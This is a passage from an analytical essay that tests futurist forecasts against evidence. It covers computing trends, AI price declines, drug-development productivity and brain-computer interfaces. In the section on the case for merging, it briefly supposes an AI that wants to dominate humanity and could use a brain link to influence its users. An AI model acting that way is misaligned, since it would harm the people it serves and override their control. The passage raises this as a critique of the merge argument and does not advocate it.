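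Long trends can also mislead when the data are better. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, plotted genome complexity against when each major group of organisms appeared, and found that it doubled every 376 million years. They extended the trend back to a single DNA base pair, which put the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, about five billion years before the Earth formed. They concluded that life began elsewhere. Most readers will find it more plausible that complexity grew at a different rate early on.

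The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil sees Moore's-law curves everywhere, even in economic output and the number of mobile phones. Phones are an especially poor example because demand must flatten once nearly everyone has one. But Peter (2005), in a review titled *The Singularity Is Near*, thought Kurzweil had argued well that extrapolating trends works better than most of the alternatives. That seems right for forecasts of a well-measured trend over the next few years.

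### Will people want that much computing?

Quiggin took the computing trend more seriously than the rest of the book. He was willing to suppose that computing would become a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, and asked how that would affect the economy. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which the use of computing rises when its price falls by 1 percent.

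If the elasticity is 0.5, a thousandfold fall in price makes people use about 32 times as much computing, and their spending on it falls by 97 percent. Computers do much the same jobs as before, almost for free, and the rest of the economy carries on. If the elasticity is 1.5, people use about 32,000 times as much computing and spend about 32 times as much on it. Computing then takes over one sector after another, and each sector starts improving at the speed of computers. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990, at least for the kinds that can be digitised. He called the situation a knife-edge because only an elasticity very close to 1 gives the familiar steady growth.

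He also suggested a reason the elasticity might stay near 1. In problems like weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes a multiple of the computing the last one took, so exponentially cheaper computing would bring only steady gains.

A price elasticity of demand for computing below 1 would be a problem for the law itself as well as for what follows from it. Kurzweil's growth rate rises because spending on computing rises, and he assumes that spending will keep rising as the price falls. At that elasticity, spending would shrink instead, and the growth rate would stop rising exponentially.

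In 2005 Quiggin put the elasticity slightly above 1. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) reposts the review and applies it to the AI boom. AI use is growing fast as AI gets cheaper, but Quiggin doubts it will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than that it will take over the economy, but says nobody can tell for sure.

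The economist Charles Jones similarly expects AI to keep improving very quickly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Kurzweil offered a quantitative theory of economic growth in the 2001 essay, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* finds him reticent about forecasts of growth in *The Singularity Is Near*, which gives critics less to test.

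### From trend to destiny

Kurzweil's largest claims go beyond economics. In his 2005 book he traces the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini show that he calls the growth of order the meaning and purpose of technological change, and the singularity our destiny. They call this a teleology, a view of history as moving towards a built-in goal.

Many critics have accused Kurzweil of making a religious argument. Fisher and Severini name the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Megan O'Gieblyn, who traces parallels with the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Kurzweil tends to play along with the comparison. He answered "Not yet" when the makers of a documentary about him asked whether God exists.

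The resemblance to religion may explain some of the book's appeal, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. The better objection is that a trend shows what happened under particular conditions, and a forecaster has to give reasons to think those conditions will last. Bostrom, who also expects superhuman AI, is more careful about this. He says it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible, and he thinks both are likely but not guaranteed.

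Fisher and Severini find that some authors who avoid Kurzweil's cosmic language also treat growth as inevitable. They argue that Suleyman, in *The Coming Wave*, sometimes treats exponential growth as simply a property of technology. They similarly argue that Modis, in using "natural" S-curves, assumes the pattern he sets out to explain.

Belief in the trend can also help keep it going. Fisher and Severini argue that people who think transformative AI is inevitable feel pressure to build it first. Chip makers did something similar when they raced to beat their shared roadmap. If belief partly explains the trend, progress could slow when investors lose confidence, long before it reaches any physical limit.

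### The pace in 2026

The strongest recent evidence for Kurzweil concerns the price of AI rather than the price of chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the tests, the price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, says the detailed measurements start in 2023, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

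Roodman and Bye estimate that this fall is six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every twenty months, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. Better software and competition presumably explain much of the rest. This is consistent with Kurzweil's view, since he always wanted to count every kind of innovation, not just smaller transistors. The pattern of the fall also fits his picture of overlapping S-curves, since the price of any one level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but two years later it falls less than fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. One reader, Nils H. Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are paying for part of the fall.

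These figures support exponential growth in price-performance. They don't show the growth rate rising, because a roughly constant 13-fold fall since 2021 is an ordinary exponential. They also measure the cost of repeating what AI can already do, which may be a poor guide to the cost of the next advance.

Pretraining loss gives a better hint of acceleration. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) looked at 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

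A single sharp change in slope could have a temporary cause. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of delayed progress at once. If so, the slope should ease off when the backlog runs out, whereas Kurzweil's law predicts that it will keep getting steeper. The data since February cover too short a period to show which prediction is right.

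Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested as a hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch.

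In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined an index that combines many tests. On that index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The second speed-up didn't compound the first, so the best models are improving about twice as fast as before, not four times. That looks more like two companies adopting the same new training method at different times than a growth rate that keeps rising.

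AI companies, whose models write code and help with research, now provide the most direct test of the premise that each generation of tools helps build the next. METR examined one of these companies in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check how much the tools are speeding up the work.

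## The claim that AI and biotechnology are converging

AI companies now use AI to improve AI, but many of the changes that futurist authors promise concern the body: cures, longer lives and better brains. To get from cheaper computing to better medicine, these authors also claim that AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and brain science are converging, meaning that they are merging into one field and speeding each other up.

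Authors often treat three different claims about convergence as one. The weakest is that the fields share tools. A stronger one is that progress in one field speeds up the others, and the strongest is that they will become a single technology with a single timetable.

The fields share tools. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century. The Covid-19 vaccines from Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech drew on computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology, since they enclose a computer-designed gene sequence in fat particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across.

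AlphaFold also shows one field speeding up another, but AI currently does far more for biology than biology does for AI. Kurzweil expected brain science to help AI in return, because engineers would copy the brain's methods once scanners could show them in enough detail. However, the language models behind most of the recent progress in AI learned mainly from text, and brain scans contributed little to them.

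Neither claim implies that AI and biotechnology will advance on the same timetable. Aircraft designers and film animators use the same computers, but aircraft designers also have to build and test their planes.

### How the authors put it

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He uses "robotics" mainly to mean AI that surpasses people. In his account, people first learn to reprogram their cells, then they rebuild their bodies with molecular machines that can do things proteins can't, and then superhuman AI takes over the work. He expects the law of accelerating returns to drive all three revolutions, which commits him to roughly a single timetable.

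Joy had already warned about the same three fields in 2000. He compared them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, which mostly required rare materials and large installations. He feared that with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, knowledge alone might be enough. His warning depends on much less than Kurzweil's promise does, because an engineered virus that copies itself would be dangerous even if nanotechnology never advanced.

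The National Science Foundation and the US Department of Commerce held a workshop on converging technologies in December 2001. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), which covered nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). The editors reasoned that all matter has the same building blocks, so engineers who control matter at the nanoscale have a common basis for the other fields. Contributors imagined direct links between brains and machines that would control cars and "ensure military superiority". One proposed a new sense, the "Giant UpLoad Process" or GULP, with which a reader could take in a whole book at once. CNET reported that some critics doubted such science-fiction promises could ever come true. In a later volume, Bainbridge and Roco wrote that the unification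 of the four fields was "rapidly taking place today".

The European Commission answered by appointing a group of 25 experts, whose conclusions the philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote up. *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) defined such technologies as ones that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". By this definition, fields converge only if someone chooses the goal. The group's examples included a battlesuit for American soldiers, a brain-controlled artificial hand at Lund University and a Norwegian proposal about waters for salmon. The group recommended engineering "for" the mind and body, such as devices that help people monitor their own health, over the engineering "of" minds and bodies that some American contributors wanted.

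This was partly political. Soft Machines' *Converging technologies in Europe and the USA* describes a London meeting about the report where much of the debate was about how Europe could set itself apart from the United States. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, people came to see the group's concept as the official European approach, although several Commission staff were pursuing largely unconnected ideas.

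The European definition is more careful, but it covers law and philosophy as well as engineering, so almost any big research project would fit it. The group's warning about complexity is more useful. Nordmann wrote that engineers could make and fit an artificial leg with little understanding of how people walk, but that it would fail dramatically. He thought some NBIC visions of cognitive enhancement made the same mistake about thinking.

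Harari's version is the most abstract. In *Homo Deus* he reports a growing scientific dogma that organisms are algorithms, meaning that living things, including their feelings, work by processing data in steps. If so, there is no deep barrier between a body and a computer, and anyone with enough data and computing power could understand people better than they understand themselves. Harari asks his readers to question the dogma. Even if it is true, it doesn't make biology easy to calculate. The weather follows known equations, but forecasters still can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month.

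In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman makes the more practical claim that AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms and biological parts) are at the centre of a cluster of technologies that help advance one another. Like Joy, he could be right that these technologies are dangerous even if the fields never merge.

### The argument that medicine will follow computing

Kurzweil's reasoning about medicine has three steps:

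1. Genes store instructions as sequences of four chemical letters, so biology is a form of information processing.
2. Technologies that process information improve exponentially.
3. Medicine that works directly on biological information will therefore improve exponentially as well.

In his 2010 review of his own predictions, Kurzweil wrote that medicine had advanced slowly because it depended on accidental discoveries, but that researchers now had "the software of life" and could edit it. They could turn genes off with RNA interference, which blocks a gene's messages, and add new genes to an adult with gene therapy. They could also design treatments on computers and test them on biological simulators, whose scale and precision he said were doubling every year.

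The meaning of "information technology" changes between the steps of the argument. A genome sequence is information, and a machine that reads it can improve much as a chip does. But a treatment has to change what happens inside a body over months or years. Kurzweil's own explanation of the law of accelerating returns makes this problem worse. He says information technologies can outlast any one method because storing, moving or computing a bit takes almost no resources. That is a good reason to expect cheap sequencing, but it doesn't carry over to testing a drug, where a patient may have to take it for a year under the care of doctors and have scans.

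He still hopes in 2026, Gefen reports, that simulation will eventually replace most of the testing. The idea is that discovery should speed up as computing did, once researchers move more of their work from the laboratory into computers. But if simulators had become twice as good every year since 2010, they would now be about 65,000 times better, and regulators still require trials in people.

### Cheap genomes and expensive drugs

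Sequencing is Kurzweil's best example. He wrote in 2010 that the cost per base pair (one letter of DNA) had halved every year since the Human Genome Project began in 1990, and he called the project "perfectly exponential". The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked what it cost the sequencing centres it funded to read a human-sized genome:

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time to halve |
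|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | about 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | about 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | about 33 months |

Over the whole period the cost halved about every 14 months, so Kurzweil was nearly right about the average. But the decline was uneven. Most of it came when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, which fits his picture of one S-curve replacing another. After 2011 the price fell more slowly than Moore's law would predict.

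Drug research, by contrast, became less productive. In 2012 the industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues described a trend they called Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. According to Think Insights' summary, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the total fall by 2010 at about a hundredfold after inflation. Over the same sixty years, sequencing, automated chemical screening and computer-aided drug design all came into wide use or became vastly cheaper.

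Kurzweil could fairly object that most of this decline happened before anyone had sequenced the human genome. The later figures are better, but they don't show the turnaround he expected. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which Scannell co-wrote, found that the decline had stopped around 2010. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, and found that efficiency had recently stabilised, but at a cost of more than $3.5 billion per new drug.

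Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* reports a lower but still rising cost of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025. The expected return on drug research had recovered to 7.0 percent that year, but would have been 2.9 percent without GLP-1 drugs, the class of diabetes and obesity treatments that includes Ozempic. The European experts had imagined a programme of converging technologies for treating obesity, but the drugs that finally worked came mostly from decades of research on gut hormones.

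Drug development has also slowed. Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly tops new biopharma ranking on launch success, development speed* reports that the median time to develop a drug rose from 7.6 years in 2011 to 10.5 years in 2025. According to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), companies added 32 percent fewer drugs to their pipelines over five years while raising research spending by 45 percent. If both figures cover the same years, each research dollar bought less than half as many new candidates as before. Some of that drop is because companies are more selective and now abandon weak candidates earlier.

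Drug approvals per dollar is a crude measure of medical progress. It counts a drug that transforms the treatment of a disease the same as one that barely improves on its rivals, so patients may have gained more than Eroom's law implies. But if medicine had started to improve like computing, even a crude measure should show it. The two series rule out a single timetable for computing and medicine, but better tools could still be speeding up biology, because drug research might have become even less productive without them.

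### Why better tools did not produce more drugs

Scannell and his colleagues gave four explanations in 2012. New drugs must compete with effective older ones that are now cheap. They compared this to a music business in which every new song has to be better than the Beatles' and the Beatles' records are free. Regulators become more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies tend to respond to trouble by spending more. Researchers overestimated how much they would gain from studying single molecules and screening huge numbers of chemicals.

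Their point about screening bears most directly on convergence. Suppose a laboratory scores N candidate drugs with a test and picks the winner. Let ρ be the correlation between a candidate's score and how well it would work in patients. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the winner will on average be better than a typical candidate by

ρ × m(N) standard deviations,

where m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws. For 1,000 candidates m is about 3.24, and for 100,000 it is about 4.38. Testing a hundred times as many candidates therefore improves the winner by only 35 percent. Raising ρ from 0.30 to 0.41 has the same effect. Scannell and Jim Bosley reached a similar conclusion in 2016: an improvement of 0.1 in the correlation can be worth as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in the number of candidates.

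Cheap computing mostly increased the number of drug candidates researchers could screen. AI could do the same, since a program can score billions of molecules, but it would help much more if it predicted more accurately what a drug will do in the human body. That requires data from humans, much of which comes from slow and expensive trials.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the most careful optimistic version of the claim. He predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results Amodei imagines, including the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers.

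Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help and what would hold it back, rather than relying on a law that covers medicine, as Kurzweil does. He describes powerful AI as something like a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments, with millions of copies able to work at once. He thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, that a small number of people make them, and that they often could have come years earlier. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general, a delay that more intelligence might have shortened.

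Amodei accepts that cells grow at their own speed, that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and that trials take time. He is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in one year, so he estimates a speed-up of about tenfold. That would be an extraordinary increase, but a single one, whereas Kurzweil expects the rate of progress to keep rising.

The crux is why trials take so long. Amodei blames weak drugs, because it takes many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The arithmetic supports him. For a standard trial that compares two equal groups, the number of patients needed in each group is about

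n = 16/d²,

where d is the benefit divided by how much patients normally vary (their standard deviation). A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. The Covid-19 vaccines worked extremely well. Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorised it that December.

Testing still took about a hundred times as long as design, even in an emergency when governments paid for factories in advance and infections were common enough to produce results quickly. Strong drugs also need large safety trials. Researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If a disease takes years to develop, showing that a drug prevents it may also take years, however effective the drug is.

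Amodei's forecast is therefore plausible mainly for diseases where a drug can have a large effect that shows quickly. It is too early to check the forecast, because even if powerful AI arrived in 2026, the earliest he thought it could, his 5 to 10 years would end between 2031 and 2036.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a company that sells AI services to drug makers. The agency doesn't record whether developers used AI, so any count depends on who compiles it. In July IntuitionLabs cited an analysis from a cancer conference that found 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small group. Only eight had completed phase 2, which gives the first real evidence of whether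 a drug works in patients.

Early trial results suggest that AI has made it easier to design safer molecules, but not yet much easier to predict which ones will help patients. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. They passed phase 1 between 80 and 90 percent of the time, against a historical norm of about half, but passed phase 2 only about 40 percent of the time, which is ordinary. If success rates in later stages stay the same, raising the phase 1 rate from 50 to 85 percent would yield 1.7 times as many approved drugs per candidate. That would be a valuable but one-off gain, and the sample is small.

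The most advanced drug from generative AI is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used AI to identify the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and then to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical development took roughly 18 months.

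Such figures deserve some caution. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, describes an early AI success against another protein, DDR1. Critics complained that the much-quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model, and that the system relied heavily on what chemists already knew about the target. Even if rentosertib's 18 months is right, it covers a small part of drug development. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026) says all stages of trials take about a decade on average. If discovery normally takes four years, cutting it to 18 months shortens the total from about 14 years to about 11.5.

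The early trial results for rentosertib are promising but limited. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports on 71 patients who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. Combining the uncertainty ranges for the two groups gives a rough 95 percent range for the difference of −11 to +248 millilitres, which narrowly includes zero. Seven patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three on placebo. Insilico's researchers called for longer and larger trials.

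Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had dosed the first patient in phase 3, the large trial whose results usually determine whether regulators approve a drug. According to Drug Target Review, the trial will enrol 320 patients in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The company announced the candidate molecule in early 2021, so testing has already taken more than three times as long as the design.

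Another drug, Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, may reach the market first. Two American companies, Nimbus and Schrödinger, found it with physics-based simulations and machine learning. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) says the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027. In a head-to-head trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients by week 16, compared with 14 percent for Sotyktu, an existing pill that blocks the same protein. People who count computer-aided design as AI could call zasocitinib the first AI-designed drug to succeed in phase 3. But its designers already knew which protein to block, so its success is weak evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease.

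## Merging brains with computers

Many futurist authors want to connect the brain to AI as well as keep it healthy. They would do this with a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. Popular accounts often blur four projects that differ enormously in difficulty:

- implants that restore a lost function, such as typing or holding a cup
- implants that give healthy people new abilities
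- a direct link between remote computers and the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of our reasoning
- uploading, which means copying a mind into a machine

In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story about Noland Arbaugh, the first patient of Elon Musk's company Neuralink, Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". The implant he received in January 2024 is much more limited. It picks up activity in his motor cortex, which controls movement, and software turns that activity into cursor movements. This is a great improvement on the mouth stick he used before, but he still reads an AI's answers on a screen, as other users do.

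Some developers deliberately blur the line between restoration and augmentation. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of the start-up Merge Labs, said in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* that the two "live on a continuum". He has a point about the hardware, since one device could do both, but the risks and benefits are very different. A paralysed person may reasonably accept brain surgery to type 20 words a minute, but a healthy person can already type 40 without it.

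### Kurzweil's route through the bloodstream

Kurzweil expects nanobots, robots small enough to enter the brain's capillaries (its finest blood vessels), to connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud. They would exchange signals with those computers and with nearby neurons. This route would avoid surgery and bring the nanobots within a few hundredths of a millimetre of nearly every neuron. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil describes the neocortex as about 300 million pattern recognisers arranged in layers. The cloud would add more layers, so people could have thoughts that their own brains are too small to produce.

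His three main books of forecasts give these dates:

| Book | Link between brain and computers | Uploading |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | By 2029, implants that improve perception, memory and reasoning | By 2099, people who exist as software greatly outnumber those with biological brains |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | In the 2030s, nanobots in the brain | By the end of the 2030s |
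| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | In the 2030s, nanobots that connect the neocortex to the cloud | In the early 2040s |

He also expects the merger to make people a million times more intelligent by 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. The predicted dates for linking brains to computers have hardly changed since 1999, so the earliest are now only a few years away.

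### Brain implants in 2026

Every BCI now in regular use restores a lost function. Neuralink, the best-known developer, makes an implant with more than 1,000 electrodes on threads thinner than a human hair, which a robot sews into the brain. On November 25, 2026, the company announced that the FDA had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's work and that the implant remains experimental.

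Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. Researchers usually calculate this as

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections)/seconds,

where N is the number of targets on the screen. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one participant passed 10 bits per second within his first week, compared with 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse. On a grid of 900 squares each correct click is worth 9.8 bits, so he was making the equivalent of about one correct click a second. That is excellent for somebody who can't move his hands, but it only matches an ordinary mouse.

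The best typing results come from BrainGate, an academic research programme. Two paralysed people typed at home by trying to move their fingers as if on a keyboard, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). The faster of the two reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6 percent of words wrong. An earlier BrainGate system that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, so the new record is about a fifth faster.

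Other devices restore movement, touch or speech. Keith Thomas, who broke his neck in 2020, can feed himself and feel his dog's fur again with implants that bypass his spinal injury. Thomas's arm strength rose by 86 percent in 35 weeks, according to Toohey (2026) in *Brain implant lets a paralyzed man feed himself and pet his dog*. Neuralink has turned one patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice he had before his illness, though Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, adds that peer-reviewed data are still pending.

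China was the first country to let a company sell an invasive brain-computer interface (BCI). Its regulator registered Neuracle Technology's NEO system on March 13, 2026, and surgeons in Shanghai implanted the first commercial unit on July 13, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). NEO's electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, so they don't pierce brain tissue, and the system helps patients move a hand with the aid of an external device. Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* reports that about 120 people in China have now lived with a BCI for more than a month.

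Electrodes inside the brain can shift, and scar tissue can weaken their signals. Only 10 to 15 percent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working after most of his threads slipped out of place. Popular Science reported the next patient's result in *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. BrainGate has the longest safety record. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System* (Rubin et al., 2023) reports 68 device-related adverse events among 14 people over a combined total of about 33 years. Six were serious, but none caused death, a brain infection or permanent disability. Neuralink has submitted results from its first three patients to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review*, but most of what outsiders know about its implant still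 comes from the company.

Neuralink has grown more slowly than Musk promised. On the last day of 2025, he said it would begin high-volume production in 2026, as Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production'* reported. An earlier plan for investors called for 117 users by the end of 2026, according to ElonX's fan-run page *Neuralink statistics*. The company counted a little over 30 users in late November.

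### A thousand electrodes and 86 billion neurons

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so an implant with 1,024 electrodes has one electrode for every 84 million neurons. Uploading would require reading everything a brain is doing, but present implants sample only a small patch of one region.

A brain implant can be useful with few electrodes, and doubling their number wouldn't necessarily make it twice as good. Arbaugh could control a cursor with perhaps 150 working electrodes, because many neurons in the motor cortex carry overlapping information about the same movement. One electrode may also pick up signals from several neurons, or from none. An implant that only sends commands might never need more than a few thousand electrodes.

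The gap does matter for Kurzweil's purposes. Going from 1,024 channels to 86 billion takes about 26 doublings. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, 26 doublings take nearly two centuries. If the number doubled every year, as Kurzweil thinks information technologies can, the 26 doublings would take until about 2052. He could reply that his link needs only part of the brain and that nanobots would start a new S-curve, as new machines did in gene sequencing. But nobody has a working nanobot, whereas laboratories already had working sequencing machines when sequencing costs collapsed.

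### How much of the nanobot route exists

Researchers have shown a few of the early steps:

| Step | In animals | In people |
|---|---|---|
| Record brain signals from inside a blood vessel | Yes | Yes, in a large vein |
| Stimulate neurons with particles and an outside magnetic field | Yes, in mice | No |
| Read individual neurons with loose particles | Not reliably | No |
| Build robots that find their own way through capillaries and stay in position | No | No |
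| Have the neocortex use remote computers as extra layers | No | No |

The company Synchron has recorded brain activity in people from inside a vein, using a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, but that vein is several millimetres wide, while a capillary is less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. *Nonresonant powering of injectable nanoelectrodes* (Kozielski et al., 2021) describes changing the behaviour of mice by applying magnetic fields to particles in the brain, but the researchers had to inject the particles there directly.

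In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that hopes to deliver particles through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. In *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, Oreskovic (2026) reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and showed only a non-functional model of the cap. Even if it succeeds, its particles won't be nanobots in Kurzweil's sense, because the cap steers them and does the computing. A true nanobot would also need a power source and a way to send data through the skull without overheating the brain.

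Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, has raised $252 million for a different method, which combines ultrasound with proteins that make neurons' activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Ultrasound reaches many centimetres into the brain, and Norman says it can resolve details of a hundred microns. A cube of human cortex a hundred microns wide holds a few dozen neurons, so the method would show far more detail than today's whole-brain scans but wouldn't separate individual cells. Core Memory points out that delivering the proteins would probably take gene therapy, that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, expects the work to take many years.

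### The case for merging

Musk and Altman give much the same reason for wanting the technology. Musk has argued for years that phones already make people part machine, but that typing with thumbs is too slow, and that a faster connection would let humanity keep pace with AI. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He reasons that if people and AI both want to be the dominant species, they will come into conflict, so everyone should be on one team.

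Their argument has four premises:

1. AI will become more intelligent than people.
2. People who stay separate from it will then lose control of their future.
3. People joined to AI would keep up with it.
4. The technology for joining them will be ready in time.

AI has advanced so quickly that the first premise needs little defence here. The second depends on what the AI is like. Altman assumes that AI will want to dominate, but Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that a merge also requires the machines to want to bring people along. An AI whose goals conflict with ours has no obvious reason to do that. It would also be dangerous to connect to a brain, since a link that can write signals would let it influence the user. If the AI is friendly, the conflict that merging was supposed to prevent is no longer a threat.

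Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a better case for the second premise, arguing that it is hard to see how people will keep a collective grasp on the world without several new technologies, including a closer fusion with machines. Losing that grasp would be a problem even with friendly AI, because people could gradually stop understanding decisions made on their behalf. But better explanations, slower deployment or trustworthy AI advisers might also help without requiring implants.

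Altman's essay doesn't clearly require a brain-computer interface. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media steer people's behaviour, and he said it could consist of everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". If that counts as merging, a merge is nearly certain, but it gives people no extra ability to keep up with AI.

Even by Kurzweil's dates, AI would match people before they could merge with it. He expects AI to reach that level in 2029 and nanobots to connect the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s. People would have to live safely alongside AI in the years between, and if they could do that, it is less clear why they would have to merge later.

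### Would more bandwidth help?

The argument that merging with computers would help people keep up with AI rests mostly on bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a brain and a computer each second. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives "much higher bandwidth" as one attraction of Merge Labs' approach. Merge Labs wants to raise bandwidth and coverage of the brain by several orders of magnitude, according to its statement on Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* page.

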